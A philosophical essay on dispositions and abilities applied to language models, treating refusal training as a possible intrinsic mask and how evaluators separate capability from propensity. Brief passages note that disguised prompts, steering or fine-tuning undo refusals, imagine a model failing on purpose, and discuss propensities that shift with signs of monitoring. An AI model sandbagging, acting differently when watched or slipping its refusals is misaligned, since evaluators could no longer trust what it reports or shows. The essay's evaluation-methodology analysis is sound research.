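The account needs a limit on which properties count. A rubber boot has the property of being made of either rubber or thin porcelain, and things with that property may break quite often when struck. That shouldn't make the boot fragile. Johansen could exclude such artificial properties, but deciding which ones to exclude raises something like the privileging problem again.

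### Aluminium, birds and rice

Choi argues that the reasoning for intrinsic masks leads to absurd results. Clarke had imagined a strong man who would lose his strength whenever he touched a heavy object. Clarke held that the man is strong until he touches one, because he has what makes people strong. By the same reasoning, aluminium would be disposed to rust, because it has the kind of microstructure that makes metals rust, although a layer of oxide forms and protects it. A healthy bird would likewise be disposed to fall out of the sky, because it has weight and only its ability to fly keeps it up.

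Clarke replies that aluminium and the bird lack these dispositions, while the strong man still has his. Choi asks for a principled way to tell the cases apart.

The defender who imagined the robot says that we can't take away aluminium's protective behaviour without turning it into a different substance, such as an alloy, whereas we can simply remove the robot's regulator. (This defender accepts that the bird is disposed to fall, because it works so hard to stay up.) But passing the robot test is only a sufficient condition for having an intrinsic fink or mask, so aluminium's failure to pass can't show that it isn't disposed to rust.

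Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, proposes instead that a disposition needs a set of circumstances as well as a stimulus and a manifestation, and that it can require the manifestation in a larger or smaller share of cases. If a bird must fly in 90% of cases to count as disposed to fly, it can also be disposed to fall in the same circumstances only if falling in 10% of cases or fewer is enough. In football, the thresholds may be low. Someone who would carry the ball all the way in 30% of attempts and drop it in 20% could have both dispositions, and one could mask the other.

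This explains the bird, but it seems to give the wrong result for Ashwell's berry. The berry is harmless nearly every time someone swallows it whole, so it cannot also have a strong disposition to do harm in the same circumstances. Choi (2017), in *Against Intrinsic Interferers*, replies that Kittle's attempt fails and that there is no prospect of a principled distinction.

Choi also imagines that every grain of rice contains a lethal compound and its antidote, mixed so thoroughly that nobody can ordinarily separate them. Calling rice poisonous would then defeat the purpose of the word, which is to tell people what they can safely eat. Johansen answers that everyday talk is usually about what Ashwell calls *superficial* dispositions, those an object shows given everything inside it. A host who tells guests that the rice isn't poisonous is right in that sense, even if the rice is strictly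 poisonous.

The dispute is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Clarke, Fara, Anthony Everett, Ashwell and Kittle as critics of Choi and Handfield's view. It also lists an unpublished paper by Bird, who had earlier defended the view. In *Reverse‐Cycle Intrinsic Finks*, Choi (2019) says the debate has neglected built-in finks that work the other way, which would give a thing a disposition just when its stimulus occurred.

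### The model trained to decline

Suppose a model answers chemistry questions well until its developers train it to decline nearly every plain request. If the relevant basis is the whole set of weights, the case against a masked ability is simple. The model would decline if asked, and so would every exact copy of it given the same request under the same conditions.

Fara's compromise probably wouldn't help. An instruction at the start of a conversation to avoid chemistry is temporary, like the milk before the lemon. Trained refusal is more like the operation because it lasts until somebody changes the weights again.

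The answer also depends on which object we mean. Handfield and Bird consider a pile of uranium that is disposed to melt down, with a fail-safe mechanism that would drop boron rods into it. The uranium has the disposition, but the whole system doesn't. Likewise, a product that combines a model with an outside filter may not be disposed to answer chemistry questions even though the model is. If the refusal is in the model's weights instead, we can draw this distinction only if we can find a part of the model that has the disposition.

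Ashwell's argument about intrinsic dispositions challenges Choi's view. Suppose that adding a steering vector disables the refusal and the model answers a plain request, with its weights unchanged. Choi can consistently say that the model was always disposed to answer *when steered* and was never disposed to answer without steering. But this makes the model's dispositions to answer depend on naming every condition that might interfere, as with the packed glass.

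The argument that refusal training only masks a model's ability in chemistry rests on the empirical premise that the training left the model's knowledge intact. Clarke can stipulate that his strong man keeps his muscles, but refusal training may have overwritten some of that knowledge. If it did, the model has lost at least part of the ability, whether or not intrinsic masks are possible.

*Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument* (Turyn, 2026) argues that when neuroscientists manipulate an agent, the manipulation masks the agent's rational abilities. Refusal training can't be an external mask in this way, because it is over before anyone uses the model. Whatever stops the answer during use has to be something the training left in the model, so the question is still whether a mask can be intrinsic.

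### Looking for a separable part

The easiest case would be a group of weights that produced refusals and did nothing else. A researcher could set only those weights to zero, much like taking the regulator off the robot. If the model then answered chemistry questions, its ability would count as masked under the robot test.

When a skill and the reluctance to use it share weights, it is less clear what removing the reluctance means. Suppose refusal training changed one weight from 0.5 to 0.7. We could attribute 0.5 to chemistry skill and 0.2 to refusal, but 0.7 is also 0.9 minus 0.2, and the value alone gives no reason to prefer either split. Similarly, a rectangular brick contains a sphere only in the sense that somebody could carve one out of it, and few people would conclude from this that the brick is disposed to roll.

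If dispositions are intrinsic, we can't use a model's history to decide whether its ability is masked. Two developers could in principle arrive at identical weights, one by adding refusals to a finished model and the other by training for both the ability and the refusals from the start. The two models would have the same dispositions, so the ability would be masked in both or in neither.

Developers sometimes store what a model learns in later training as a separate set of numbers, which the program adds to the original weights. They can also merge the two sets into one. The merged model computes the same outputs, apart from rounding, but no longer has an obvious part to remove. It would be strange if merging destroyed an ability without changing what the model does, so having a separable part can't be what matters most.

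Johansen's account only needs a suitable property P, which might be a pattern spread across many weights, but it is hard to say which property that is. If P is having exactly these weights, then every model with P refuses. If P is having the weights in the first half of the network, the other half can be almost anything, and most models with P will produce nonsense. Poisonous flesh has much the same effect in many kinds of berry, but half a network does very little without a matching half. P would have to fix enough of the network to preserve the model's ability to do the chemistry, while still allowing models with P to differ in whether they refuse.

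Function alone doesn't give us a reason to choose the model's chemistry skill over its refusals as the relevant property. Handfield and Bird suggest that evolution might help pick out the parts of a brain that count as modules, and training might play a similar role for a model, but this developer trained for both chemistry and refusals.

Suppose nobody can separate the skill from the reluctance, either as parts or as properties. On Choi and Handfield's view, the model isn't disposed to answer plain requests. The robot test can't show otherwise, and there is no separate property for Johansen's account to apply to. At most, the model would *become* disposed to answer after certain changes. Sydney Shoemaker called this a conditional power, like the power of a knife-shaped piece of butter to cut wood if it turns to steel.

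But a model can be much closer to having an ability than the butter is. Suppose a developer retrains the model only on examples of answering questions about cookery and history, and it then correctly answers questions about molecules it has never seen. The new examples contained no chemistry, so the model's knowledge of chemistry must already have been in its weights. The robot argument therefore works here without a detachable part, because we can check what the retraining supplied. An opponent of intrinsic masks could still deny that the model was disposed to answer before the retraining, but would have to grant that its knowledge of chemistry survived the refusal training. Retraining that had to teach the model chemistry would be more like turning the butter to steel.

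## Capability as what a system would do if it tried

Philosophers disagree about whether a model trained to decline chemistry questions is still disposed to answer a plain request. But a plain request may be the wrong stimulus to consider. Someone might be able to dance a samba while reciting the alphabet, to take an example from Vetter and Jaster's *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (2017), without being at all disposed to do so. If we asked for a demonstration, we would probably get a refusal. We would still say that this person can do it, because an attempt would succeed. This suggests the *conditional analysis* of ability:

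S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

G. E. Moore defended a version of this view in the early twentieth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds a similar idea in Hume. The view is the simple conditional analysis of dispositions, with trying as the stimulus. It also seems to divide capability from propensity in the right place, since propensity concerns whether the system tries and capability concerns whether the attempt would succeed.

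### Agents who cannot try

Keith Lehrer imagined having a pathological aversion to the red sweets in a bowl, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. His hands work, so he would take one if he chose to. But he can't bring himself to choose one, so he is unable to touch them even though the conditional is true. In Peter van Inwagen's starker example, Betty is in a coma and can't raise her arm. Yet if she tried, she would have to be awake, and then she would have no reason to fail.

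A defender could say that the analysis covers only *non-psychological* ability, which Lehrer's character has. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the ordinary notion of ability has psychological requirements too. That is probably right about ordinary speech, but someone testing a dangerous model may care more about the non-psychological kind, since someone else might find a way to remove the model's aversion.

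The analysis also fails in the other direction. A good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. She presumably had the ability to make it, but it is false that she would have made it if she had tried, because she did try.

### General, specific, narrow and wide abilities

One reply to the golfer case is that "ability" has two senses. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and a ball has the *specific* ability to serve: she can do it here and now. If she is miles from a court and has no racquet, she has only the *general* ability, which she keeps even when circumstances prevent her from using it. Perhaps the golfer had the general ability to make such putts but lacked the specific ability on this occasion, and the conditional analysis is about specific abilities. Vetter and Jaster point out that this reply commits us to saying that if someone tries to pick up a coin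 and it slips, they were unable to pick it up.

Kadri Vihvelin also distinguishes *narrow* from *wide* abilities. A narrow ability depends only on the agent's internal makeup, so exact duplicates under the same laws of nature share all their narrow abilities. A wide ability also depends on the surroundings. The player without a racquet has the narrow ability to serve but lacks the wide one.

A person can have one kind of ability and lack another. Kittle's *Abilities to do otherwise* illustrates this with Vihvelin's example of two equally good cyclists. Selene is sober, while Tom has just finished a bottle of vodka and can hardly stand. Tom still has the skill, and in that sense the general ability to ride, but for now he lacks the narrow ability. If someone locks Selene in her house, she keeps the narrow ability but loses the wide one. A model behind an external filter is like Selene in the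 locked house. A model trained to decline is more like Tom because the obstacle is internal, although it won't wear off by itself as Tom's will.

Kittle's point that a disposition needs a set of circumstances applies to abilities too. When Ann asks whether her frail father can walk, she wants to know whether he can cross fifty metres of flat ground, not whether he can climb a steep hill. Someone who can jump 1.2 metres on Earth can jump about 6.8 metres on the Moon with the same strength. The claim "this model can work out molecular weights" is incomplete until we say whether the model may use a calculator and how much text it may write before answering.

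### Vetter's objections

Michael Fara, Vihvelin and others, known as the *new dispositionalists*, hold that an ability is a disposition. On Fara's version, to be able to A is to be disposed to A when one tries to A. This allows for many cases in which someone tries and fails to do what she is able to do, because a disposition can remain even when something masks it, or keeps it from showing. A gust of wind that carries a golfer's ball away masks her ability, just as packing masks a glass's fragility.

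Betty is still a problem, because she may be disposed to raise her arm when she tries, even though she can't try. Fara replies that nothing can be disposed to respond to a condition it can't be in, so a rubber ball nailed to a wall isn't disposed to bounce when dropped. But by that reasoning, salt in an unbreakable container wouldn't be soluble. Vihvelin says instead that an ability can be a bundle of dispositions, including dispositions to form intentions in response to reasons. Vetter and Jaster respond by imagining a coma that prevents every mental state but leaves intact the mechanisms that lead from one to another. Betty would then have every disposition she needs to add 279 and 315 in her head, but there is still a good sense in which she can't do it. In that sense, an ability requires being able to start the process as well as having the mechanisms to finish it.

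In *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, Vetter argues that trying is often the wrong trigger. A cyclist on a wet road makes dozens of small corrections without trying to make any particular one, yet she exercises her ability in each. Some abilities even fail when people try to use them. A poet may sit at a desk for days and produce nothing, then think of a poem while washing the dishes. She is a very able poet even though she isn't disposed to write poems when she tries.

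Fara allows indirect ways of trying, such as doing long division in one's head to fall asleep. On this view, the poet could try to write by washing the dishes. Vetter objects that this makes trying too easy. A deaf person can have an operation to help them hear, and anybody can jump three metres with a trampoline, but *acquiring* an ability or getting help is different from having the ability now.

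A person can also be able to do something without being disposed to do it whenever they try. Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, but he nearly always fails when he tries.

Leaving trying out of the definition makes it too broad. If an ability is a disposition to do something successfully when one does it at all, then everyone has the ability to run 100 metres in five seconds, because anyone who did so would have done so successfully. Vetter concludes that perhaps no single analysis covers all abilities, and warns against applying an analysis that suits piano playing to something else without further argument. The warning matters for language models because their abilities may have more in common with reading than with piano playing. People who can read often take in an advertisement even when they try to ignore it.

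### Three requirements for a model's capabilities

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to models without assuming that models have intentions. To test for a capability, an evaluator needs a set of *queries* and a standard of success for each. For addition, a query might be the pair (23, 34), and success is the output 57. A *prompting strategy* turns the query into text, such as "What is 23 + 34?". The strategy is one of the *background conditions*, along with how the program splits text into tokens and how it picks words from the model's scores. (Drawing the line there is a choice about what counts as the model, which matters when somebody steers it.)

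Harding and Sharadin set three requirements. The first is *reliability*. Other things being equal, the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence of a capability. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token uniformly at random. It has some chance of producing any answer that a real model has produced, but it can do almost nothing.

The second requirement is to separate *competence* from *performance*, a distinction introduced by the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is an underlying capacity, and performance is how it shows on a particular occasion. Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries, may fail in a badly lit room without losing his competence. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Millière and Rathkopf stress that each can occur without the other. A student who cheats performs well without competence,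 and an anxious student may perform badly despite knowing the material.

How a task is presented to a model can affect how well the model does on it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) attributes models' well-known difficulty counting the letter r in "strawberry" to their receiving tokens instead of letters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model that can't answer in the format a test requires may still give the right completion a higher probability than the wrong one.

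What Harding and Sharadin call the *orthodox* view takes care of these two requirements:

M is able to A if and only if there are some background conditions in which M reliably As across the queries.

They think most people in the field work with something like this. It lets an evaluator keep looking for a better prompt after the first one fails. But it also counts coincidences as capabilities, which their third requirement, *non-coincidence*, rules out. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is the right answer, but nobody would take it as evidence that the model can add.

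This example doesn't quite refute the orthodox view, because the success isn't reliable: the same instruction would produce the wrong answer to 24 + 34. But the example is easy to repair, because a prompting strategy can be any rule for turning queries into inputs, including one that works out the correct sum and writes it into the instruction each time. With that strategy, a model that could only copy would get every sum right, and the orthodox view would wrongly imply that it can add.

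Less contrived coincidences occur in practice. Harding and Sharadin cite a 2019 study in which BERT, an early language model, scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from others, largely by using shortcuts. For example, it accepted any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its scores fell on examples designed to make the shortcuts fail.

### How a model can try

Their solution is to put a conditional inside the orthodox view:

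A model is able to do a task if and only if there are some background conditions under which, across the queries, it reliably succeeds at the task whenever its output is best explained as aimed at doing it.

Harding and Sharadin call the if-clause "trying", but their account doesn't depend on whether that word is apt. The clause requires only that one explanation of the output be better than its rivals. Because a good explanation predicts what would happen if things were different, they propose a test. An output is directed at A-ing if it changes when the input changes in ways that matter to A-ing, and stays the same when the input changes in other ways.

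| Instruction before "What is 23 + 34?" | Change 23 to 24 | Change "+" to "plus" | Trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 becomes 58 | Still 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever I ask | Still 57 | Still 57 | No, it ignores the numbers |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | Probably a new number | Probably a new number | No, it varies for no relevant reason |

A model can try and fail. If it gave 56 for the first sum and 57 for the second, and rewording made no difference, it would count as trying to add and getting it wrong. The definition has to allow for this, because otherwise every attempt would count as a success.

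However, a model can pass both parts of the test without trying to add. If it multiplied the numbers instead of adding them, it would output 782, then 816 after the change from 23 to 24, and it would still output 782 if only the wording changed. We can still rule out addition by comparing the explanations, because "it is multiplying" predicts 816 exactly and "it is adding badly" doesn't. We also need to decide carefully which changes should affect the answer. Benzene and toluene are different molecules, but each has one ring, so a model that counts rings correctly should give the same answer for both.

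Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way to apply their definition. They note that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant. They also accept that behaviour may not be enough to determine what an output is directed at, and that researchers may have to examine the model's internal computation.

In practice, evaluators would run many queries under several sets of background conditions and discard every output that wasn't an attempt at the task. If the model reliably succeeds in the remaining attempts under at least one set of conditions, it has the capability.

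### A lucky run

A program that guesses at random on ten questions with four options each will get them all right about once in a million runs. Anthony Kenny's hopeless darts player likewise hits the bullseye once in a lifetime. Neither has the ability, and Harding and Sharadin's account gives this result because the program's guesses would change if someone reran or reworded the questions.

How often a model must succeed to count as capable is less clear. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as within a model's capability only if the chance of success exceeds a fixed threshold above zero. It also calculates that after no successes in 128 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/128, or 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Someone who could recognise a right answer would have about a 98% chance of getting at least one in 200 attempts from a model with a 2%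 success rate.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that solves nine of ten tasks in at least one of four attempts, but solves no task in all four. Its score is 90% if one success per task is enough and zero if every attempt must succeed. Harding and Sharadin let the threshold vary with the capability. A single success at producing hate speech may be enough to cause concern. One performance can also be convincing evidence of a human ability, as in Kenny's example of pushing one's wife across Niagara Falls in a wheelbarrow on a tightrope.

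### A prompt that carries the answer

The repaired version of the 57 example is a harder test of the account, and the result depends on what the evaluator changes. If the evaluator changes 23 to 24 and lets the prompting strategy write a new prompt, the instruction becomes "output 58", and a model that only copies the answer outputs 58 and seems to be adding. To detect the copying, the evaluator has to make the change in the finished prompt and leave "output 57" in place. A model that only copies then outputs 57, which is no longer the correct sum.

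A prompt could also list the answers to all 800 questions in the molecule test described earlier. The output would then change with the molecule and stay the same when someone reworded the question. Only a molecule missing from the list would reveal that the model was looking up the answers. Harding and Sharadin treat memorised answers in much the same way. On their view, a model that has memorised the answers to a set of questions lacks the general ability but has a specific ability to answer questions in a setting where no new ones appear.

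Ordinary help falls between these cases. A prompt that lists atomic weights still leaves the model to count the atoms and add up the total, just as an exam that provides a periodic table still tests chemistry. Success shows less about the model when the prompt supplies more of the solution, but there is no obvious point at which help becomes an answer.

### A skill that appears only after fine-tuning

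Fine-tuning is further training on a chosen set of examples, and it changes a model's weights. Harding and Sharadin therefore say it produces a different model. If a model can't do chemistry under any background conditions but its fine-tuned successor can, only the successor has the capability.

They add that if the fine-tuning needed very little compute compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. This only partly fits their definition, under which the original model had the ability only if some prompt or other background condition would have brought it out. Quick fine-tuning may suggest that such a condition exists, but if none does, the original model lacked the ability under this definition, however little the fine-tuning had to add.

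That seems too strict for the model that regained its chemistry after retraining on cookery and history. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a conception that suits this case better, in which a model has a capability for addition if some circuit inside it can add, whether or not that circuit is ever active. But we need to find the circuit, and a circuit that nothing can activate resembles Betty's intact machinery. The amount of retraining needed to restore a skill is a separate measure with its own problems.

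### A model that always declines

The account handles ordinary refusal training without much difficulty. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training makes a model much less likely to try but, for most capabilities, doesn't change whether it would succeed if it tried. Their evidence is that the training changes the weights relatively little, that carefully chosen prompts get around it, and that further fine-tuning easily undoes it. If a model correctly answers chemistry questions disguised as part of a story, it tries and succeeds under some background conditions, so it has the capability.

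Suppose instead that a model declines every chemistry question under every possible prompt. After the evaluator discards the outputs that aren't attempts, none are left, so the success rate is zero out of zero, which is undefined. In elementary logic, "if the model tries, it succeeds" is true whenever the model doesn't try, so this model would count as able to do any chemistry, even chemistry nobody has discovered. We could ask what it *would* output if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin doubt that this has a definite answer when "trying" means so little.

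Harding and Sharadin are inclined to say that perfect refusal training would remove the ability, and they recognise that this raises Lehrer's problem again. They suggest borrowing a repair from Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues, on which S can A if there is some *practically available* action such that S would A if S tried to do that action. Lehrer's character has no practically available action that would put a red sweet in his hand. For a model, Harding and Sharadin propose that an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce an output that counts as doing it.

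The repaired definition gives the intended verdict, but it makes a model's capabilities depend partly on its propensities, because "propensity" means something close to how likely a model is to do something.

### Whether trying brings propensity back

A definition of capability can mention trying without making capability depend on how often a model tries. Similarly, the definition of fragility mentions blows, but a glass's fragility doesn't depend on how often people hit it. This answers the simplest form of an objection that someone might raise even without the repair, that defining capability in terms of trying already brings in propensity. Suppose one model attempts 10% of the questions and gets 90% of those right, while another attempts 90% and gets 10% of those right. Both answer 9% of all the questions correctly, but the first succeeds far more reliably when it tries. Harding and Sharadin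 recommend reporting separately how often a model tries.

The objection is stronger when a model chooses what to attempt. If the first model attempted only the easiest tenth of the questions, its 90% score is weak evidence of how it would do on the rest. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, but we still wouldn't know how well it would do on the others if it tried.

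Trying also comes in degrees. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use the capabilities they have. Their score is

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance).

Suppose random choices would produce a tower 15 cm high, and full use of the model's skills would produce one 18 cm high. If the model builds a 16.5 cm tower, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.5. A model with poor skills can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

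In one task, Everitt and colleagues had eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The models could measure each block as often as they liked, but every measurement contained a random error, so taking several gave a better estimate. The researchers first had each model estimate the height of a single block, and used its errors to simulate how well it could choose blocks for the tower. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task, and most did worse than their measuring skill allowed. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its estimated best.

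A model like this is plausibly trying to build a tall tower, since its choice of blocks depends on their measured heights. But it isn't trying very hard, so its success rate when it tries reflects both its skill and its propensity to make an effort. Harding and Sharadin can reply that their definition refers to the best background conditions, which would include the prompt that gets the most effort. The definition is reasonable, but no evaluator can be sure of having found that prompt. Everitt and colleagues face the same difficulty, because they estimate capability from small tasks and must assume that these demand less motivation than large ones.

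A model could also fail on purpose. Suppose it works out each sum and then adds one, giving 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, regardless of how the question is worded. By the two-part test, it is trying to add and failing every time. An evaluator who noticed the pattern would more likely conclude that it outputs the correct sum plus one, which it could hardly do without being able to add. If the errors were less regular, the model might simply look incompetent.

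The objection is therefore a bigger problem for measuring capability than for defining it. The definition separates skill from willingness, except for a model that never tries, but an evaluator who sees only outputs has to assume something about one to estimate the other. Statistical models of test results, such as the one in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), make such assumptions explicit. Evidence from inside the model being tested could also help. If its activations contained the correct sum before it gave the wrong one, inability to add would be a poor explanation of the error.

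## Propensity, and how tests tell it from capability

Handfield and Bird remark that someone can be capable of smoking without being disposed to smoke. A lifelong non-smoker, for example, is able to smoke. We could test how well she can do it by making it harder, with damp matches or a strong wind. We could test how inclined she is by keeping the matches dry and changing her reasons, offering her a cigarette at a party, after bad news, or for a thousand pounds. An evaluator who sees only a model's outputs can make the same two kinds of change.

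### Demands and incentives

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, build their definitions on this difference. A capability is a disposition whose chance of showing varies with the demands of the task, such as the length of the numbers in a sum. A propensity is a disposition whose chance of showing varies with the incentives of the situation, such as whether anyone seems to be watching. They write both in the same way:

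p(v | π, θ).

Propensity is the probability of a behaviour v, given the features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system. To measure it, an evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies π, and records how often v occurs.

In their arithmetic example, v is a correct final answer, and π covers the number of steps, the length of the numbers and the amount of carrying. Suppose a model gets 99% of three-digit sums right, 60% of eight-digit sums and 5% of twenty-digit sums. Those three figures describe its capability better than an average would, because the average depends on how many sums of each length the test contains. Voudouris and colleagues compare a benchmark average to dipping eight objects in a cup of tea, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, and reporting the tea's temperature as 62.5% because five of them reacted. That score depends on which objects were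 chosen as well as on how hot the tea is.

They also want the evaluator to define what makes a task demanding before testing. If "difficult" only means that models tend to fail, then saying a model failed because the question was difficult explains nothing.

For propensity, their example is the chance that a model gives advice it is supposed to withhold. They suggest varying how well the user justifies the request morally, how urgent the user's need seems, and whether there are signs of monitoring. None of these makes the advice any harder to write. (They call this a propensity for honesty, which is an odd name for it.)

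Manley and Wasserman's proposal needed a way to weigh possible cases against each other. Measuring a whole curve avoids this, because a curve gives a separate probability for each kind of case without combining them. But anyone who wants a single score still has to weigh the cases.

Voudouris and colleagues accept that every disposition has a causal basis, but claim that we can measure a model's dispositions without understanding its internals. For example, we can find the force at which a glass breaks without knowing about its molecules, and how long a sum must be before a model gets it wrong without knowing how the model adds. This seems right for any situation that an evaluator can set up.

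It is less clear whether tests can tell propensity from capability in situations that nobody can set up. For example, it would be unethical to ask a model to design a working virus to see whether it can. Voudouris and colleagues suggest testing harmless tasks with the same structure and extrapolating, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without pulling it apart. This works only if the harmless tasks make the same demands as the dangerous one, which Voudouris and colleagues call the main scientific challenge. Two models could have identical results on the harmless tasks and still differ on the dangerous one, perhaps because only one had learned the relevant virology. Examining their internals might then be the safest way to tell them apart.

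Voudouris and colleagues add that the evaluator has to state which system the result describes, since a model and a product that adds filters to it can have different propensities.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. Voudouris and colleagues count the code among the frameworks that call for assessing both, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a reason to study propensities.

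### Two models with the same score

Suppose a test has 300 questions. A bold model attempts all of them and a cautious model attempts only 100, but each gets 90 right. Both score 30%, although the cautious model is right on 90% of the questions it attempts and the bold one on only 30%.

An evaluator could separate them by changing the demands and the incentives one at a time. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

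| Condition | Bold model | Cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Original test | 300 attempted, 90 right (30%) | 100 attempted, 90 right (30%) |
| Easier questions | 300 attempted, 240 right (80%) | 110 attempted, 108 right (36%) |
| No penalty for wrong answers | 300 attempted, 90 right (30%) | 200 attempted, 150 right (50%) |

The bold model improves a lot when the questions get easier and not at all when the penalty goes, so what holds it back is skill. Reluctance is a bigger obstacle for the cautious model. We can write the score as a product:

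P(success) = P(attempt) × P(success given an attempt).

On the original test, the formula gives 1 × 0.3 for the bold model and 1/3 × 0.9 for the cautious one. It holds whenever a model can't succeed without making an attempt. The formula would be more useful if incentives affected only the chance of an attempt and demands affected only the chance that an attempt succeeds, but the table shows how both assumptions can fail. With easier questions, the cautious model made ten more attempts. With the penalty removed, it made a hundred more than on the original test and got only 60 of those right, so its success rate per attempt fell from 90% to 75% because it had been choosing the questions it found easiest.

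Effort causes a worse problem because it comes in degrees. A model might attempt every question, and get 50% right when it answers hastily and 90% when it works carefully. If it is careful with a quarter of the questions, it scores 60%. If the promise of a reward makes it careful with three quarters, it scores 80%. The attempt rate is 100% both times, so the formula counts the whole improvement as skill, although the model has learned nothing. The tower-building experiment by Everitt and colleagues suggests that effort varies like this in practice.

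Voudouris and colleagues' definitions can account for effort, since they allow the chance of a correct answer to depend jointly on demands and incentives. Varying the difficulty while holding the reward for success fixed shows the model's capability, and varying the reward while holding the difficulty fixed shows its propensity to make an effort. The evaluator still has to choose the reward at which to measure capability. The best choice is probably whichever reward makes the model do best, as on Harding and Sharadin's account.

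A few features of a situation are both demands and incentives. A tight deadline makes a task harder and also gives a reason to cut corners. Voudouris and colleagues allow that other categories may also be useful, and mention the time available for deliberation as one possibility.

### A curve with one side and a curve with two

Psychologists who design exams have a standard formula for the way success depends on ability, the *two-parameter logistic model*:

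P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here θ is a single number for the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a controls how sharply the chance of success depends on the gap between them. The chance of success never falls as ability rises. It is 0.5 when ability equals difficulty. With a = 1, it is about 0.88 for someone two units above the difficulty and 0.12 for someone two units below.

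Extra propensity can hurt. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Daniel Romero-Alvarado and colleagues imagine a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. Someone too cautious takes the certain $10, someone reckless goes for the $500, and only someone in between makes the choice that pays best. The researchers therefore give each question a window from b_l to b_u, the range of propensities that lead to the right answer, and multiply two logistic curves:

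P(success) = A σ(a′(θ − b_l)) σ(a′(b_u − θ)).

The left-hand curve is low when θ is below the window, and the right-hand curve is low when θ is above it. The constants A and a′ correct the plain product of the two curves, which is too low for a model in the middle of the window. With slope a = 1 and no correction, a model at θ = 1, the middle of the window [−2, 4], would succeed with probability σ(3)², or about 0.91. In the narrower window [0.5, 1], a model in the middle would succeed with a probability of only about 0.32.

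That can't be right, as another example from the paper makes clear. A model has to choose the pot with more money in it. The red pot holds $100, and the blue pot holds $101 in one question and $200 in another. The window is much narrower for the $101 question, because even a slight fondness for red leads to the wrong choice. But a model with no colour preference should get both questions right every time. (The pots also show how these windows relate to incentives: a bigger reward for choosing blue makes the window wider.)

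If r is half the width of the window, the corrections are

a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)².

For the window [−2, 4], r is 3, so a′ is about 1.40 and A is about 1.03. The probability of success is now exactly 1 at the midpoint, about 0.52 at either edge, and about 0.06 two units outside. The correction puts the probability at the edges slightly above 0.5, but with a slope of 1 the excess is never more than 0.07, whatever the window's width.

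If the upper edge goes to infinity, the right-hand curve becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for ability. A capability is then the special case in which no amount is too much. This sorts dispositions by the shape of a curve, whereas Voudouris and colleagues sort them by what the evaluator varies, so the two methods may disagree. For example, a model's readiness to break a rule might rise steadily with the reward for breaking it, which would give a one-sided curve even though that readiness is clearly a propensity.

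The window needs two edges because its midpoint alone can't distinguish a question that requires perfect neutrality from one whose answer has nothing to do with the propensity. Both windows are centred at zero, but the first is [0, 0] and the second covers the whole line.

### Pushing models with prompts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the formula on twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, and on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. They used about 350 easy questions for each propensity, so that wrong answers would reflect bias rather than lack of skill. One question offers a red car that gets 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that gets 14.9 and a yellow one that gets 21.2. The yellow car is the right answer, and the question's window is [−2,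 2], so only an extreme preference for red or blue should make a model answer wrongly. GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, set the windows by applying written rubrics to the questions, without seeing any responses.

The researchers then put instructions in front of the questions, at seven levels from −3 (an absolute preference for one side) to +3 (an absolute preference for the other), and estimated the θ that made each model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the level they asked for and the level they measured was at least 0.9, so the measurement responds to changes in the propensity it is supposed to measure.

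It's unclear, though, whether they changed the model's propensity. The instruction for strong risk aversion told the model to take the safe option unless the risky one had a massive advantage, such as more than twice the expected value. Following that rule takes some capability, and it isn't obvious that a model that follows it has acquired a preference for safety.

Some of the low correlations also look like measurement failures. The paper lists GPT-4o among the models that resisted instructions about introversion, with a correlation of 0.60. But its measured values rose steadily from level −2 to level +3, as they should. The problem was at −3, where the estimate of 1.44 had a standard error of 1.96, making it too imprecise to be useful. A small model, Llama 3.2, measured as an extreme risk-seeker with no instructions (−2.79), yet its value was only −0.27 when told to seek risk at all costs.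 It may have been getting the sums wrong, in which case the questions weren't easy enough for it and the test mistook its lack of skill for a propensity.

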